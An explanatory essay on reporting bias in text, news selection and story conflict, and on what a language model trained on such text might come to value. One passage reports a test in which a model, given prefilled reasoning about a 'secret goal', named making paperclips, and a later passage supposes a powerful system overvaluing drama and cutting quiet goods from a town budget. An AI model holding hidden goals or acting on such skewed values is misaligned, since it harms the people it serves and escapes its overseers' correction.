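# Conflict, crisis and drama in news and fiction, and what a system trained on such text would learn to value

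## Why text is a skewed sample of human life

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. Writers give murders, rescues, love affairs and disasters far more room than they take up in daily life, and skip most of the sleeping, commuting and washing up. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) named this bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, as a problem for anyone who wants a computer to learn about the world by reading. Much of the earlier work had assumed, wrongly for large parts of life, that what appears often in text happens often. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from writing, so they learn from this skewed record.

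The evidence came from a corpus, which is a large body of text that someone has collected for study or for training a language model. Google had gathered this one from public web pages around 2006, and Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* puts its size at 1,024,908,267,229 words. Brants and Franz (2006), in *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1*, released the counts of single words and of phrases up to five words long. Gordon and Van Durme looked up some ordinary and some less ordinary human doings:

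| Word or phrase | Times it appears |
|---|---|
| spoke | 11,577,917 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

In web text from 2006, "murdered" appears about four times as often as "breathed", although everyone breathes all day and hardly anyone commits a murder. "Was late" appears fifteen times as often as "was on time". "Laughed" is more common than "murdered", and "spoke" is more common than either, so the text was not all about violence. A taste for drama also can't explain the whole skew. Phrases such as "my eyes" and "her eye" appear 18,455,030 times, more than a thousand times as often as the matching phrases with "gallbladder" (17,419), although nearly everybody has both body parts.

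These are word counts, and a single notorious killing can put the word "murdered" on thousands of pages. What a system learns also depends on how it processes the text. Gordon and Van Durme ran a second check with Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may breathe". Knext produced the claim about breathing 41,215 times and the one about murder 16,890 times. This reverses the order of the raw counts, partly because Knext discards any mention of murder that doesn't specify a victim.

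### Why the ordinary goes unwritten

Gordon and Van Durme trace reporting bias to two pressures on anyone who writes or speaks: to be informative, and to be interesting.

The demand for informativeness goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation follow tacit rules of cooperation. Under the rules about quantity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. The second requirement skews text because it leads writers to leave out what readers already assume. Nobody writes about "the man with two legs" or reports paying for a book and then owning it. The demand for interest is social and psychological. People talk about topics that attract them, however common or rare those topics are.

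The paper draws several hypotheses from these pressures. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of what they say. The more they value something, the more likely they are to mention it, even when it is no surprise. For example, a report on a forest fire covers the homes and the dead but rarely mentions the chipmunks. People leave out trivial facts even when they are unusual, so they report a pregnancy but not a scratch on someone's left bicep. Some knowledge, such as that solid objects persist and that people cannot walk through walls, rarely appears in text because people learn it before they can talk.

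These hypotheses make conflicting predictions about something like a safe walk home. People value it a great deal, which should make them write about it more, but they also expect it, which should make them write about it less. The paper has no rule for which effect is stronger. The counts for "was on time" suggest that the effect of expectation often is, which matters for anyone trying to infer what people care about from how much they write about it.

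Triumphs are as eventful as disasters, so text can over-represent good news too. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, yet "won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. Similarly, "won the academy award" appears 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" 4,551 times. The mix of good and bad news should also vary by genre, as Gordon and Van Durme expected. Newspapers have their own reasons to prefer rare and bad events, and fiction needs conflict to make a plot.

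A bigger corpus does not correct the skew if the people writing it have the same habits of leaving things out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that learn from images paired with captions. People caption a photo "at the game today!" and do not add that 37 people are standing behind a field. In LAION, a web-scale collection of such captions, the researchers estimated that only 0.1% of captions actually described where one thing was in relation to another, while the word "black" alone occurred in 3.2%. Models did badly on questions about position, number, negation and time order. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not fix this by default. When caption writers were given more detailed instructions, they used two to three times as much counting and spatial language for the same pictures. The study covered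 only photo captions, not writing about murder or contentment, but its reasoning applies there too.

Text does contain indirect evidence of what is ordinary. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I hadn't slept in days" is worth saying only because people normally sleep daily, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme proposed mining sentences like these for knowledge of what is normal. They considered this a partial remedy, and noted that even passing references to planes involve crashes far more often than landings.

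### From events to mentions

A simple formula separates what happens from what people write. Take some kind of event, and let *N* be the number of times it occurs. Let *r* be its mention rate, the average number of written mentions per occurrence. A corpus that catches a fixed share of all writing then contains a number of mentions *M* with

*M* ∝ *N* × *r*

For two kinds of event, *a* and *b*, the share drops out:

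*M*ₐ / *M*_b = (*N*ₐ / *N*_b) × (*r*ₐ / *r*_b)

Using the ratio of mentions to estimate the ratio of events assumes that the two mention rates, *r*ₐ and *r*_b, are equal. If they are not, the estimate is wrong by a factor of *r*ₐ / *r*_b.

Gordon and Van Durme's figures for transport accidents allow a worked example. They set crashes in the United States in 2006 beside the number of times the web corpus contained phrases such as "car crash" or "plane accident". Dividing mentions by crashes gives a rough mention rate:

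| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | about 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | about 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

Cars crashed about 52,000 times as often as planes, but web pages mentioned car crashes only about three times as often, so a plane crash got on average around 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Per mile travelled, motorcycles crashed about three times as often as cars and about 650 times as often as planes, but motorcycle crashes got less than half as many mentions as plane crashes.

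The 18,000 figure illustrates the method but is not a measurement. The crashes are from one country and one year, while the mentions come from web pages about any country and any year, including pages about films and novels. A search for "car crash" also misses pages that say "pile-up" or "wreck" instead.

The count of 83 plane crashes also depends on which accidents are included. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Accidents by Mode* lists 1,611 air accidents for 2006, of which 1,523 were in general aviation, a category that excludes airlines, commuter carriers and air taxis. Counting all 1,611 gives about 375 mentions per plane accident, which is about 930 times the rate for cars. But the car figure covers only crashes with a police report, so the true rate for cars is below 0.4 mentions per crash and the gap is wider. Planes still get far more mentions per crash than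 cars under either count, though the size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts as a crash.

### How the skew reaches a language model

The first stage of building a language model is called pretraining. The model receives the start of a document, such as a news article or a page of a novel, and predicts the next piece of text. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that continuation slightly more probable. It repeats this across an enormous collection of text.

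A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues whatever document it is given, whether that is the opening of a murder mystery or half a bus timetable.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example dialogues between a user and an assistant, and use ratings from people or other programs to make good answers more likely.

Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts text, so a perfect base model would reproduce the formula's *M*, with plane crashes and murders in the proportions in which people write about them. The model might still work out something about *N*, since the corpus also contains encyclopedias, actuarial tables and very possibly the Bureau's list of accidents. Evidence on how well models correct for the skew is mixed. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020)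 found that early models partly made up for how seldom people mention common things but overestimated very rare ones. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that much larger models overcame some of the bias when asked for the typical colours of objects.

People have the same difficulty when they can learn about something only through words. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the inadequate colour information in sighted people's speech. On most other subjects, human readers can check what they read against their own experience, which a model in pretraining cannot do.

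Fiction may matter more to what a model learns than its factual content would suggest. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the characters in its corpus, real and invented, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they say they are unsure how complete this account is. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4 was given the start of its private reasoning, already written up to a mention of its "secret goal", and it continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Paperclips are a stock element of stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. The test introduced the idea of a secret goal, but the choice of paperclips seems to have come from the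 pretraining text.

### What it means to overweight something

A system that learned from skewed text might overestimate how common dramatic events are. This is a factual error, and a table of accident statistics can correct it.

A model might have accurate beliefs about how rare emergencies are and still give them too much attention. It might keep bringing up remote dangers when someone asks for help planning a holiday, much as a nervous passenger can know that flying is safe and still think of little except a crash during take-off. Some unevenness of attention is useful, as Gordon and Van Durme point out. On learning that John is a person, it is better to infer that he probably has a job than that he has skin cells.

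The remaining possibility is that the system values or fears dramatic events too much. It might know how rare rescues are and mention them no more than it should, but still rank one heroic rescue above many years in which nobody needed rescuing. Accident statistics would not correct this, because the mistake is not about how often anything happens.

How often a word appears in text may affect how highly a trained system scores it, though the evidence is thin. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during post-training, standing in for human raters. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports a test of whether ten reward models gave higher scores to more common English words. All ten did on a prompt about the "best", eight did on one about the "greatest", and seven did on one about the "worst". Pleasant words are more common in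 English, which might explain the pattern. After an adjustment for this, the numbers were two, five and eight, so the effect mostly disappeared for "best" but persisted for "worst". The test concerned word frequency and did not examine whether reward models give higher scores to eventful lives than to uneventful ones.

The skew matters most when it affects what a system values. Dramatic goods and harms are intense and eventful, such as heroism, romance, violence and catastrophe, while quiet goods are uneventful, such as routine, safety, company and contentment. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because of the role of human text in its training. If those concepts overrepresent drama as the text does, a powerful system that learned from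 writing what a good human life is might preserve or arrange eventful lives and neglect contented ones. If it controlled a town's budget, for example, it might fund the festival and the helicopter ambulance and cut the bus that takes pensioners to their weekly card game.

A system trained on such text might instead give so much weight to preventing dramatic harms, such as murders and plane crashes, that it disrupted the everyday routines of the people it was protecting, such as a card game. None of this would happen unless the skew in the text became a skew in what the model values, post-training left it in place, and somebody gave the system enough power to act on it.

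## How news selection favours rare and bad events

Rare and bad events have an advantage at most steps of news selection, though at some steps it is small. An event gets into a newspaper only if it happens quickly enough to make a story, a journalist hears about it, and an editor prefers it to the day's other news. Someone then writes a headline, and readers decide whether to click.

In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Galtung and Ruge, two peace researchers in Oslo, proposed twelve factors that determine which events become news. They compared choosing the news to turning the dial of a radio. Something is always happening to everybody, even if it is only sleep, and all of it together makes as little sense as every station playing at once, so the listener has to pick a station.

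### Reaching a journalist

The first factor Galtung and Ruge list is frequency, meaning the time an event takes to unfold. A daily paper can best cover events that start and finish between two issues. A murder usually does, so the next morning's paper can carry the whole story. A dam takes years to build, and no single day's work on it makes news until the dam opens.

Taken alone, this filter favours sudden events of any kind, and it excludes slow disasters as much as slow improvements. But because harm tends to happen faster than improvement, the filter ends up favouring bad news. Parents spend many years bringing up a child, for example, and an accident can kill the grown adult in a second. Promoters of a good cause who have a press officer can get round the problem by staging an event, such as an opening ceremony.

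Journalists never hear about most of what happens, as *News Values* points out, and what they do hear depends partly on who tells them. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, cite research suggesting that short-staffed newsrooms favour stories that arrive ready-made, as press releases or photo opportunities, and avoid those that cost a lot to pursue. This preference has little to do with how bad the news is, since a company can announce a prize as easily as the police can announce an arrest.

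More people handle foreign news than domestic news. Galtung and Ruge collected 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and calculated that four foreign press agencies had supplied about 87% of them. Seven or eight people might handle a report before it was printed. Galtung and Ruge supposed that each of them selects by the same factors, then plays up whatever made the item newsworthy.

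Under that assumption, small preferences multiply. If a bad event were one and a half times as likely as a good one to get past each of eight people, the page would over-represent bad events by a factor of 1.5⁸, or about 26. The 1.5 is only an illustration, and Galtung and Ruge could not measure the true figure because they had no independent record of what had happened in the three countries.

### What editors look for

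Scholars call the criteria editors use to choose stories "news values". Harcup and O'Neill published a list of ten in 2001, based on lead stories in the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph*. For the 2016 paper, they read 711 lead stories published in ten British newspapers in November 2014 and extended the list to fifteen. The table groups the values from these two lists and the earlier Norwegian one by what they favour.

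| What it favours | Galtung and Ruge, 1965 | Harcup and O'Neill, 2001 | Harcup and O'Neill, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, conflict and danger | Negativity | Bad news | Bad news, conflict, drama |
| Surprise and rarity | Unexpectedness | Surprise | Surprise |
| Good news | None | Good news | Good news |
| Powerful or famous people and countries | Elite nations, elite people | Power elite, celebrity | Power elite, celebrity |
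| Large or extreme events | Threshold | Magnitude | Magnitude |
| What the audience knows, expects or cares about | Meaningfulness, consonance | Relevance | Relevance |
| Stories already in the news | Continuity | Follow-up | Follow-up |
| Fun | None | Entertainment | Entertainment |
| What suits the medium or the outlet | Frequency, unambiguity, personification, composition | Newspaper agenda | Exclusivity, audio-visuals, shareability, news organisation's agenda |

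Most of these values are neutral between good and bad. Composition, for example, is the wish for a balanced page, so a dull domestic item can be printed because everything else that day is foreign. Drama covers rescues and escapes as well as sieges and accidents. An event doesn't need to satisfy every value. Galtung and Ruge argued that a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another, so an earthquake, which nobody caused, has to be worse than a crime to get the same attention.

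Even the good news on these lists is dramatic. Harcup and O'Neill's examples are recoveries, breakthroughs, cures, wins and celebrations. A quiet good, such as a safe street or a contented marriage, satisfies almost none of the news values unless somebody famous is involved. Galtung and Ruge also noticed that much of a report on how the king spent his birthday could be true of anybody's birthday, but a newspaper has no particular reason to pick anybody else's.

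Harcup and O'Neill counted how often their original ten values turned up in the 711 newspaper stories. They did the same for 25 entries on lists of the news stories that people in Britain shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014. One story could count under several values.

| News value | Newspaper lead stories (of 711) | Most-shared stories (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 442 | 14 |
| Surprise | 345 | 16 |
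| Entertainment | 332 | 17 |
| Power elite | 216 | 3 |
| Celebrity | 145 | 5 |
| Good news | 137 | 5 |

Bad news appeared in 62% of the newspaper stories and good news in 19%. *The Times* ran about six bad stories for every good one, while the *Daily Express* ran fewer than two. Harcup and O'Neill acknowledge that deciding what counts as bad news takes judgement. Some stories were both good and bad news, such as one about Britain barring an American who gave lessons in misogyny.

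Galtung and Ruge suggested four reasons why bad news gets reported more easily than good news. Bad events happen quickly. People tend to agree that they are bad, whereas a supposedly good event often pleases some readers and annoys others. Bad news may also suit readers who are already anxious. Finally, it is more surprising, at least in a culture that takes progress for granted. Galtung and Ruge predicted that good news would be more surprising where people expect decline, as when an important person is ill and newspapers seize on the slightest improvement.

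These ideas are plausible but hard to test. *International News*, a critique in the *Journal of Peace Research*, found most attempts to test Galtung and Ruge's theory unsatisfactory, partly because they neglected data from outside the media. It added that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. The counts from British newspapers also lack outside data. If 62% of lead stories contain bad news, editors may be choosing bad events over good ones, or unusually many bad things may have happened that November. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a record of events compiled by someone other than journalists.

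### Causes of death and causes in the news

Such a record exists for deaths because governments count them. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage that year in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It included the twelve most common causes, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. These fifteen causes accounted for 76% of the year's roughly 3.1 million deaths.

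The researchers measured coverage by searching Media Cloud, an open database of news articles, for keywords linked to each cause. They counted an article only if it used those keywords more than once, which removed most passing mentions. They then calculated each cause's share of the deaths and of the articles.

Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although homicide caused less than 1% of the deaths and terrorism killed 16 people. The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics. Fox News gave somewhat more space to homicide and the *New York Times* somewhat more to terrorism.

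Dividing a cause's share of coverage by its share of deaths gives an over-representation factor. A factor of 1 means that coverage matches deaths. For heart disease and cancer together it is

7% ÷ 56% = 0.125

so they received one-eighth of the coverage that their share of deaths would predict. In the *New York Times*, the factor for homicide was 43 and the factor for terrorism was over 18,000.

This factor is closely related to the mention rate. If *M* is the number of articles about a cause and *N* the number of deaths from it, then

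(*M* ÷ all articles) ÷ (*N* ÷ all deaths) = (*M* ÷ *N*) ÷ (all articles ÷ all deaths)

The right-hand side is the number of articles per death from that cause, divided by the number of articles per death across all fifteen causes. Dividing one cause's factor by another's therefore gives the ratio of their articles per death. A homicide got roughly 43 ÷ 0.125, or about 340, times as many articles as a death from heart disease or cancer.

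The figure for terrorism needs more caution. According to the methodology (Acisu, 2025), the search included articles about terrorism in conflicts anywhere in the world, while the death count covered only the United States. Hamas attacked Israel in 2023, so many of the articles were probably about people who died outside the United States. The factor is also unstable because the number of deaths is so small. If terrorists had killed 32 people in the United States instead of 16, the factor would have halved without any change in the coverage.

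Sixteen deaths are about 0.0007% of the total, so a factor of 18,000 implies that terrorism took up about an eighth of the *New York Times* coverage. An earlier version of the comparison, republished by Nieman Lab (2019), put terrorism at 0.06% of deaths worldwide in 2016. Dividing the same share of coverage by that figure gives a corrected factor of around 200. The years don't match, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it still indicates that terrorism was heavily over-covered.

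The homicide search had a similar but smaller problem. Its keywords included "assault", "shooting" and "violent crime", so it also picked up attacks in which nobody died. The heart disease search was also broad enough to include articles about high blood pressure.

Acisu ran the same searches on more than 200 American news sources and got similar shares, with more about cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less about terrorism. Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes a separate study by Calvin Isch of 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, which is about 11,600 times as many articles per death. The attacks of 11 September 2001 fall within that period and lowered the terrorism ratio by greatly increasing the number of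 deaths.

Isch also found that articles about violent and sensational risks used more negative emotional language and more often discussed what governments should do. Articles about chronic diseases were more neutral and mostly suggested changes in individual behaviour. A reader would therefore find far more about homicide than about heart disease, and would see homicide treated as a public emergency and heart disease as a matter of diet.

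The published shares may slightly exaggerate the skew in a whole newspaper used to train a language model, because they exclude articles that mention a cause of death only once. This exclusion often cut the number of articles by half or more, and by more for causes with little coverage, such as cancer, stroke and Alzheimer's disease. Many of the lost mentions came from obituaries, which name the illness once and otherwise describe the person's life.

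### Headlines and clicks

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, specialised in stories people would share. Once a story was chosen, the editors often had to propose 25 headlines for it, and the site tested the most promising ones by showing them to different visitors at random.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained the records of 22,743 of these randomised trials, which ran from January 2013 to April 2015. The trials contained about 105,000 headline variants, which visitors saw more than 370 million times and clicked about 5.7 million times. Some trials had varied only the picture, so the researchers excluded those with a single headline and analysed the remaining 12,448. They used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words and estimated how each affected the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided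 by the number of views.

In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each added negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each added positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Because visitors saw the variants at random, the researchers could attribute the difference to the wording rather than to who was reading. The results were similar with other sentiment dictionaries.

These changes are relative to an average click-through rate of only 1.39%. A million views produced about 13,900 clicks, and one more negative word would have added about 320. The difference between headlines in a single trial could be much larger. In one trial, a headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click-through rate of 0.92%, while one asking for twelve minutes in support of the troops had a rate of 0.21%.

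The effect of a negative word depended on the emotion it expressed. As the researchers had predicted, words associated with sadness increased clicks and words associated with joy reduced them. They had also expected fear and anger to increase clicks, but fearful words reduced them and angry words had no clear effect. Upworthy's visitors seem to have preferred sad headlines to frightening ones, which fits badly with the newsroom saying "if it bleeds, it leads".

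Homicide gets 43 times its share of coverage, and most of that gap probably arises when editors decide what counts as news. These trials measured what Galtung and Ruge called distortion, which is the playing up of an item after somebody has selected it. They compared different headlines for the same story, so they could not show whether readers would choose a story about murder over one about kidney disease. The 2.3% effect is also far too small to explain the gap.

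Upworthy was also an unusual outlet. It was famous for clickbait, and its click-through rates fell over time, perhaps because readers tired of the style. The 2.3% figure may not apply to the *New York Times*. But Upworthy marketed itself as a source of positive news, which made it a less likely place to find a preference for the negative. Its visitors presumably came for positive news and still clicked more often on the gloomier headlines.

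Positive words were slightly more common than negative ones in Upworthy's headlines, at 2.83% of all words against 2.62%. This does not contradict the result, because the word counts reflect what the editors wrote, while the trials measured how readers responded. Positive words outnumber negative ones in most large collections of text, so one would expect a small surplus in headlines even if readers preferred negative ones.

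Upworthy tested headlines to find the one that drew the most clicks, so clicks directly affected the text. Other newsrooms use clicks less mechanically. Harcup and O'Neill cite a study of the five largest newspapers in the Netherlands, which found that clicks influenced which stories editors selected, and a study of more than 300 American editors that supported this finding. Readers' preference for bad news can therefore lead editors to favour it too, whatever the editors themselves find interesting.

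Shares on social media are another source of feedback. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* argues that sharing negative articles more would encourage journalists to write more of them. On their own, the top stories in Harcup and O'Neill's 2014 sample would have encouraged lighter news. The story with the most Facebook interactions was a set of pictures of a lighthouse covered in ice, and the most tweeted was about cooking treats for dogs.

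### How audiences react to bad news

Clicks record what people choose but not why they choose it. One explanation is negativity bias, the tendency to notice, remember and pass on bad things more than equally strong good ones. Psychologists often explain this bias by saying that missing a threat can do more harm than missing something good. A person who ignores a storm warning may die, but someone who misses a story about a dog rescuing a boy loses very little.

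In 2019 the political scientists Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir tested whether the bias towards negative news exists around the world. Earlier studies had relied mainly on young, white American students. The Los Angeles Times' *Why does so much news seem negative?* (2019) reported that the team recruited 1,156 people in 17 countries, including some from marketplaces in Ghana. Each person watched seven BBC World News reports in random order, some negative and some positive, while sensors recorded their heart rate and sweating, which are signs of attention and arousal.

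On average, people reacted more strongly to the negative reports, but roughly two in five showed no bias or reacted more to the positive ones. The results also varied by country. *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* (Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) reports a statistically significant effect on skin conductance, a measure of sweating, in nine of the 17 countries.

Dubèl and colleagues repeated the skin conductance test in the Netherlands with 97 people and four of the original clips. The negative clips showed a burning town in Peru and food shortages in Niger, and the positive ones showed zoo gorillas returning to the wild and an eleven-year-old making animated films. Negative news again increased arousal, but the effect was less than half as large as in the original study (a standardised effect of 0.019 against 0.042) and was not statistically significant. The effect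 across both datasets was 0.039, which was significant, but nearly all of the combined data came from the original study.

When Dubèl and colleagues asked viewers directly, the viewers rated the positive clips as more arousing than the negative ones, at 6.45 against 4.76 on a nine-point scale. They frowned more at the negative clips, so they clearly registered the news as bad. The study used only two clips of each kind, so the ratings may reflect reactions to specific content, such as gorillas, more than to good news in general.

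People's bias toward bad news is small on average and varies widely, so editors have some choice. Soroka concluded that there is an audience for more positive news, and he and Yanna Krupnikov argued in *The Increasing Viability of Good News* that overwhelmingly negative coverage is not inevitable. Audience reactions may also explain less of the skew in coverage than they seem to. If two in five people don't react more to bad news, editors who lead with it most days are also responding to something else, such as the speed of events or the habits of the newsroom.

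### Should news reflect how often things happen?

Journalists could fairly reply that nobody wants a newspaper that covers causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and a paper that led with those deaths would carry the same headline each morning. Our World in Data agrees that such a paper would be boring and soon go out of business, and admits that its own coverage is not proportional to the size of the problems either. Much of what readers pay for is information they could not have guessed, and reports of rare events provide it.

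This is a good defence of reporting homicide more than its share of deaths would suggest. It applies to good events too, since a rare piece of good luck is just as hard to guess. It is a weaker defence of the whole pattern, because some neglected facts are also new and surprising. Childhood cancer deaths in the United States have fallen sharply over the last fifty years, and death rates from heart disease have also fallen a great deal, but few readers could have guessed how far. These improvements did not happen on any particular day, so a daily paper had no event to put on its front page.

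## Why stories depend on conflict

Novelists can make up events, so most of the pressures that keep contentment out of newspapers don't apply to them. Novels and films are still full of trouble, and the true stories people tell about themselves are much the same. The usual explanation is that a list of events becomes a story only when something goes wrong, or at least goes differently from what people expect.

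### What makes an event worth telling

The American linguist William Labov spent decades collecting spoken stories from people who weren't known as storytellers. In 1970, in Columbus, Ohio, Harold Shambaugh told him what had happened in a bar in Buenos Aires. Shambaugh was drinking with his shipmates when a Norwegian sailor accused him of sitting with the sailor's woman. Shambaugh shoved him and told him to go away. The next thing he knew, he was lying on the floor covered in blood, and somebody was telling him not to move his head because his throat was cut. The story takes twelve lines, and about a third of any audience gasped when Labov retold it.

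Labov noted that anyone who tells a story talks for longer than a normal turn in conversation, and listeners expect something in return. If they don't get it, they think "So what?" and the teller loses some standing. A reportable event is one that justifies the extra time. Which events qualify depends heavily on the audience, but Labov thought that death, sex and moral indignation almost always do.

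William Labov's 1997 paper "Some Further Steps in Narrative Analysis" defines the most reportable event in a story as the one that is less common than any other in it and has the greatest effect on the needs and desires of the people involved. Finding two identical pebbles doesn't qualify because it affects nobody, and a good night's sleep doesn't because it happens too often, though it matters a great deal. By this definition, an everyday good can hardly ever be the point of a story, however much people value it.

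Labov argued that tellers build the rest of the story backwards. They choose the most reportable event, ask how it happened, and add an earlier event that explains it. They repeat this until they reach something ordinary, which needs no explanation because people always do that sort of thing. Shambaugh, for example, didn't need to explain why sailors in port were sitting in a bar.

Storytellers also leave out dramatic events that belong to a different story. One of Shambaugh's friends had hit the Norwegian with a chair and killed him, but Shambaugh's story was about his own narrow escape, so he mentioned the killing only when Labov asked what happened next.

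The rarer an event is, the less willing people are to believe it, so someone telling an extraordinary true story has to work harder to be convincing. Novelists also need to be plausible, but nobody will accuse them of lying, so they have more room for unlikely events such as murders and long-lost twins.

Labov admitted that the study of narrative rarely proves anything, and his best evidence was how audiences reacted. The psychologist Jerome Bruner (1991), in *The Narrative Construction of Reality*, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. People know the expected order of events in familiar situations, such as ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant, which psychologists call a script. An account that only follows the script seems pointless, so Bruner argued that a story worth telling must be about a breach of it.

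A pleasant breach can also make a story, as when a diner finds that a stranger has paid the bill. But Bruner also drew on the critic Kenneth Burke, who divided drama into five elements: an agent, an act, a scene, a purpose and the means used. When these fit together badly, the result is what Burke called Trouble. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Nora is a rebellious woman in a respectable middle-class home. Trouble doesn't have to involve a fight, and Bruner thought a story could end without resolving it.

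Some stories fit this theory badly. *Expectations and Experientiality* (2016) discusses accounts of what somebody habitually does, might do or plans to do, none of which need a breach. *Tellability* (Baroni, 2011), a survey of research on what makes stories worth telling, describes work by Elinor Ochs and Lisa Capps on everyday conversation. They found that some people, when a partner asked about their day, described it reluctantly and didn't try to make it sound important. The partner presumably wanted company more than news. Such stories are full of undramatic good things, but people seldom write them down, so few can end up in a corpus.

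Baroni also cites the linguist Neal Norrick, who argued that some experiences are too intimate or frightening to tell. In another study Baroni describes, a man disabled in an accident first told a story that people accepted, but they preferred not to hear his later account of the daily chaos of his life. Stories may therefore under-represent some of the worst harms, especially long and shapeless ones, as well as the quiet goods.

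### From Aristotle to Freytag's pyramid

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle advised writers of tragedy to use events that arouse pity and fear, and that surprise the audience while following from what came before. Baroni cautions against treating this advice about one kind of drama as a theory of all stories.

The German writer Gustav Freytag, in *Technique of the Drama*, drew the action of a play as a pyramid that rises from an introduction to a climax and falls to a catastrophe, with turning points along the way. The table applies his scheme to *Romeo and Juliet*, one of his main examples.

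| Stage | What it does | In *Romeo and Juliet* |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Sets the place, time and mood | Two families brawl in the street |
| Exciting force | Starts the action | Romeo decides to go to the Capulets' masked ball |
| Rise | Builds interest in stages | The ball, the garden scene, the secret marriage and Tybalt's death |
| Climax | Brings the results into the open | The lovers spend a night together and part |
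| Fall | Turns events against the hero | Juliet takes a sleeping potion |
| Final suspense | Offers a moment of hope | Friar Laurence might still arrive in time |
| Catastrophe | Ends the struggle | Both lovers die |

Freytag thought that some of these stages were optional, but that every play needed an exciting force. He held that serious dramatic work begins only when this force appears, and that the playwright should convey the characters' circumstances briefly before then. He even warned against a long, quiet opening because it might satisfy the audience instead of preparing them for the main action.

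He was just as strict about what comes after the struggle. He accepted that a real person may survive a terrible struggle and build a new life, but he wrote that drama "shall not and can not represent" this. Under his rules, a play can show a little ordinary life at the start but none at the end.

Freytag was advising playwrights, mostly on tragedies, and he did not count how often they did what he recommended. But later writers took up similar advice. *The significance of plot without conflict* complains that writing workshops and online guides now treat conflict as a dogma, and that some call a plot without it impossible.

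### What a writer adds to an ordinary evening

Suppose Joan, a retired bus driver, gets home at six on a Thursday. She heats some soup, washes the bowl, watches a quiz show, beating two of the contestants, and goes to bed at ten. She has had a pleasant evening, but there is no story in it. A writer could turn it into one as follows.

1. Choose an event to build towards. At nine o'clock Joan's brother, who hasn't spoken to her for eleven years, knocks on the door.
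2. Work out how it came about. He wants to sell their late mother's house and needs Joan's signature, because his business has failed. The writer can begin with the soup, since Joan always has soup on a Thursday and nobody will ask why.
3. Give Joan something to want. So far the visit is only odd. If she was hoping to live in the house herself, it becomes a threat.
4. Make the outcome uncertain. Joan could sign, refuse or pretend to be out. The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan, whose work Baroni summarises, argues that events make better stories when they could have gone in more ways.
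5. Bring the matter to a head. They quarrel, he lets slip that he has already pawned their mother's ring, and Joan throws him out. Then she goes after him down the street in her slippers.
6. End it. Joan signs, he buys back the ring, and they have lunch together every Sunday for the next twenty years.

The first step introduces a breach, and the third turns it into a conflict, even though there is no physical violence. The third and fourth steps together create narrative tension, which is a reader's uncertainty and concern about how a story will turn out. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since Joan also didn't know who would win the quiz show, and that created no narrative tension.

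The soup is the only detail left from the original evening. It remains because readers can't recognise an interruption unless they know what was interrupted. The ending covers about a thousand Sunday lunches in half a sentence, though they may well be the best thing that happens to either character.

The writer could have given Joan good luck instead. If she wins the lottery at nine o'clock, her evening is only enough for an anecdote. To fill a novel, most writers would have her lose the ticket or have her brother claim half.

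### Stories that seem to have no conflict

The best-known alternative to Freytag's scheme is a four-part form called kishōtenketsu in Japanese. It began in Chinese poetry, and writers in China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam have used it for centuries. It consists of an introduction, a development, a twist and a conclusion that brings the parts together. *The significance of plot without conflict* makes the popular case that the form can hold a reader's interest through exposition and contrast, without a struggle.

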